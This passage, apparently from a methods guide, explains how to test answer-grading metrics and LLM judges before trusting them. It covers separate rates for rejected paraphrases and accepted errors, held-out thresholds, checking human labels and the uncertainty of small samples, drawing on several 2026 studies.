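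### Testing a metric before trusting it

A single accuracy figure can make the worse metric look better because it depends on the mix of paraphrases and errors in the test. Suppose metric A accepts 95% of paraphrases and 60% of errors, while metric B accepts 80% of paraphrases and 10% of errors. On a test with equal numbers of each, A is right 67.5% of the time and B 85%. If 95% of the test answers are paraphrases, A is right about 92% of the time and B about 81%. Rates of agreement with human annotators have the same weakness. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that an LLM judge agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers, but that figure doesn't show how the judge handled wrong answers.

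A better test works as follows:

1. For each question, write several paraphrases of the reference and several minimal errors, covering the kinds of hard case listed earlier. Match their lengths, and make sure that the errors don't always share fewer words with the reference than the paraphrases do.
2. Have people check every label without seeing the metric's scores.
3. Choose the threshold on one set of questions and measure the results on another. Keep all the answers to one question in the same set.
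4. Report the share of paraphrases rejected and the share of errors accepted as two separate figures, each with its margin of uncertainty.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to seven LLM judges that had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed the claim, for example from saying that a method works in one river basin to saying that it works in all basins. Human annotators decided which edits changed the claim. The judges kept the same verdict for 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Testing only the harmless edits would have made these judges look excellent, but even a judge that gives every answer the same verdict would score 100% on those edits. The 31.9% may not carry over to factual answers, where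 errors are often more obvious than an overstatement.

Chen and colleagues also show that comparing metrics at their default thresholds can be misleading, because a worse metric may catch more errors by rejecting more of everything. They therefore get a graded score from each judge, choose the cutoff themselves, and compare judges at the same rate of stability. For graders, this means adjusting each threshold until all reject the same share of paraphrases, then comparing how many errors they accept.

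The labels need checking because rewording often changes more than its writer intends. *perturber* (2026) presents a tool for automatic edits meant to preserve meaning, but an LLM judge found that they did so in only 67% of cases on average, compared with 15% for edits designed to change the content. Paraphrased household instructions fared better in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), where people judged that 324 of 328 kept their meaning. The four failures all came from replacing single words, such as "pot" with "saucepan".

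Wrong labels can also make a judge look less accurate than it is. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 answers that judges had flagged even though the answers avoided a planted error. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, genuine error. For mathematics, Xin (2026) avoided human labelling in *Where the Verifier Fails* by generating rewritten answers that are equivalent by construction, so every rejection is false. Gupta and Joshi report that four common checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. The rewrites measure only false rejections, so a checker that accepted everything would score 100%.

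Choosing a metric's threshold on the test data gives that metric an advantage, which BERTScore had in the comparison with ParaPLUIE. The practice is common, and El Assadi and colleagues used it for embedding models but not for the LLMs that answered yes or no.

Small samples also make false acceptance rates uncertain. In the pilot study by Feng and colleagues, a metric that looked for the reference anywhere in the answer accepted 2 of 26 wrong answers, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 25%. Even a metric that accepts none of 100 errors could have a true rate of around 3%.

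If the metric will be used as a training reward, testing it on a fixed set of answers isn't enough, because the model's answers change as it learns. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the two error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted independent check alongside the reward.
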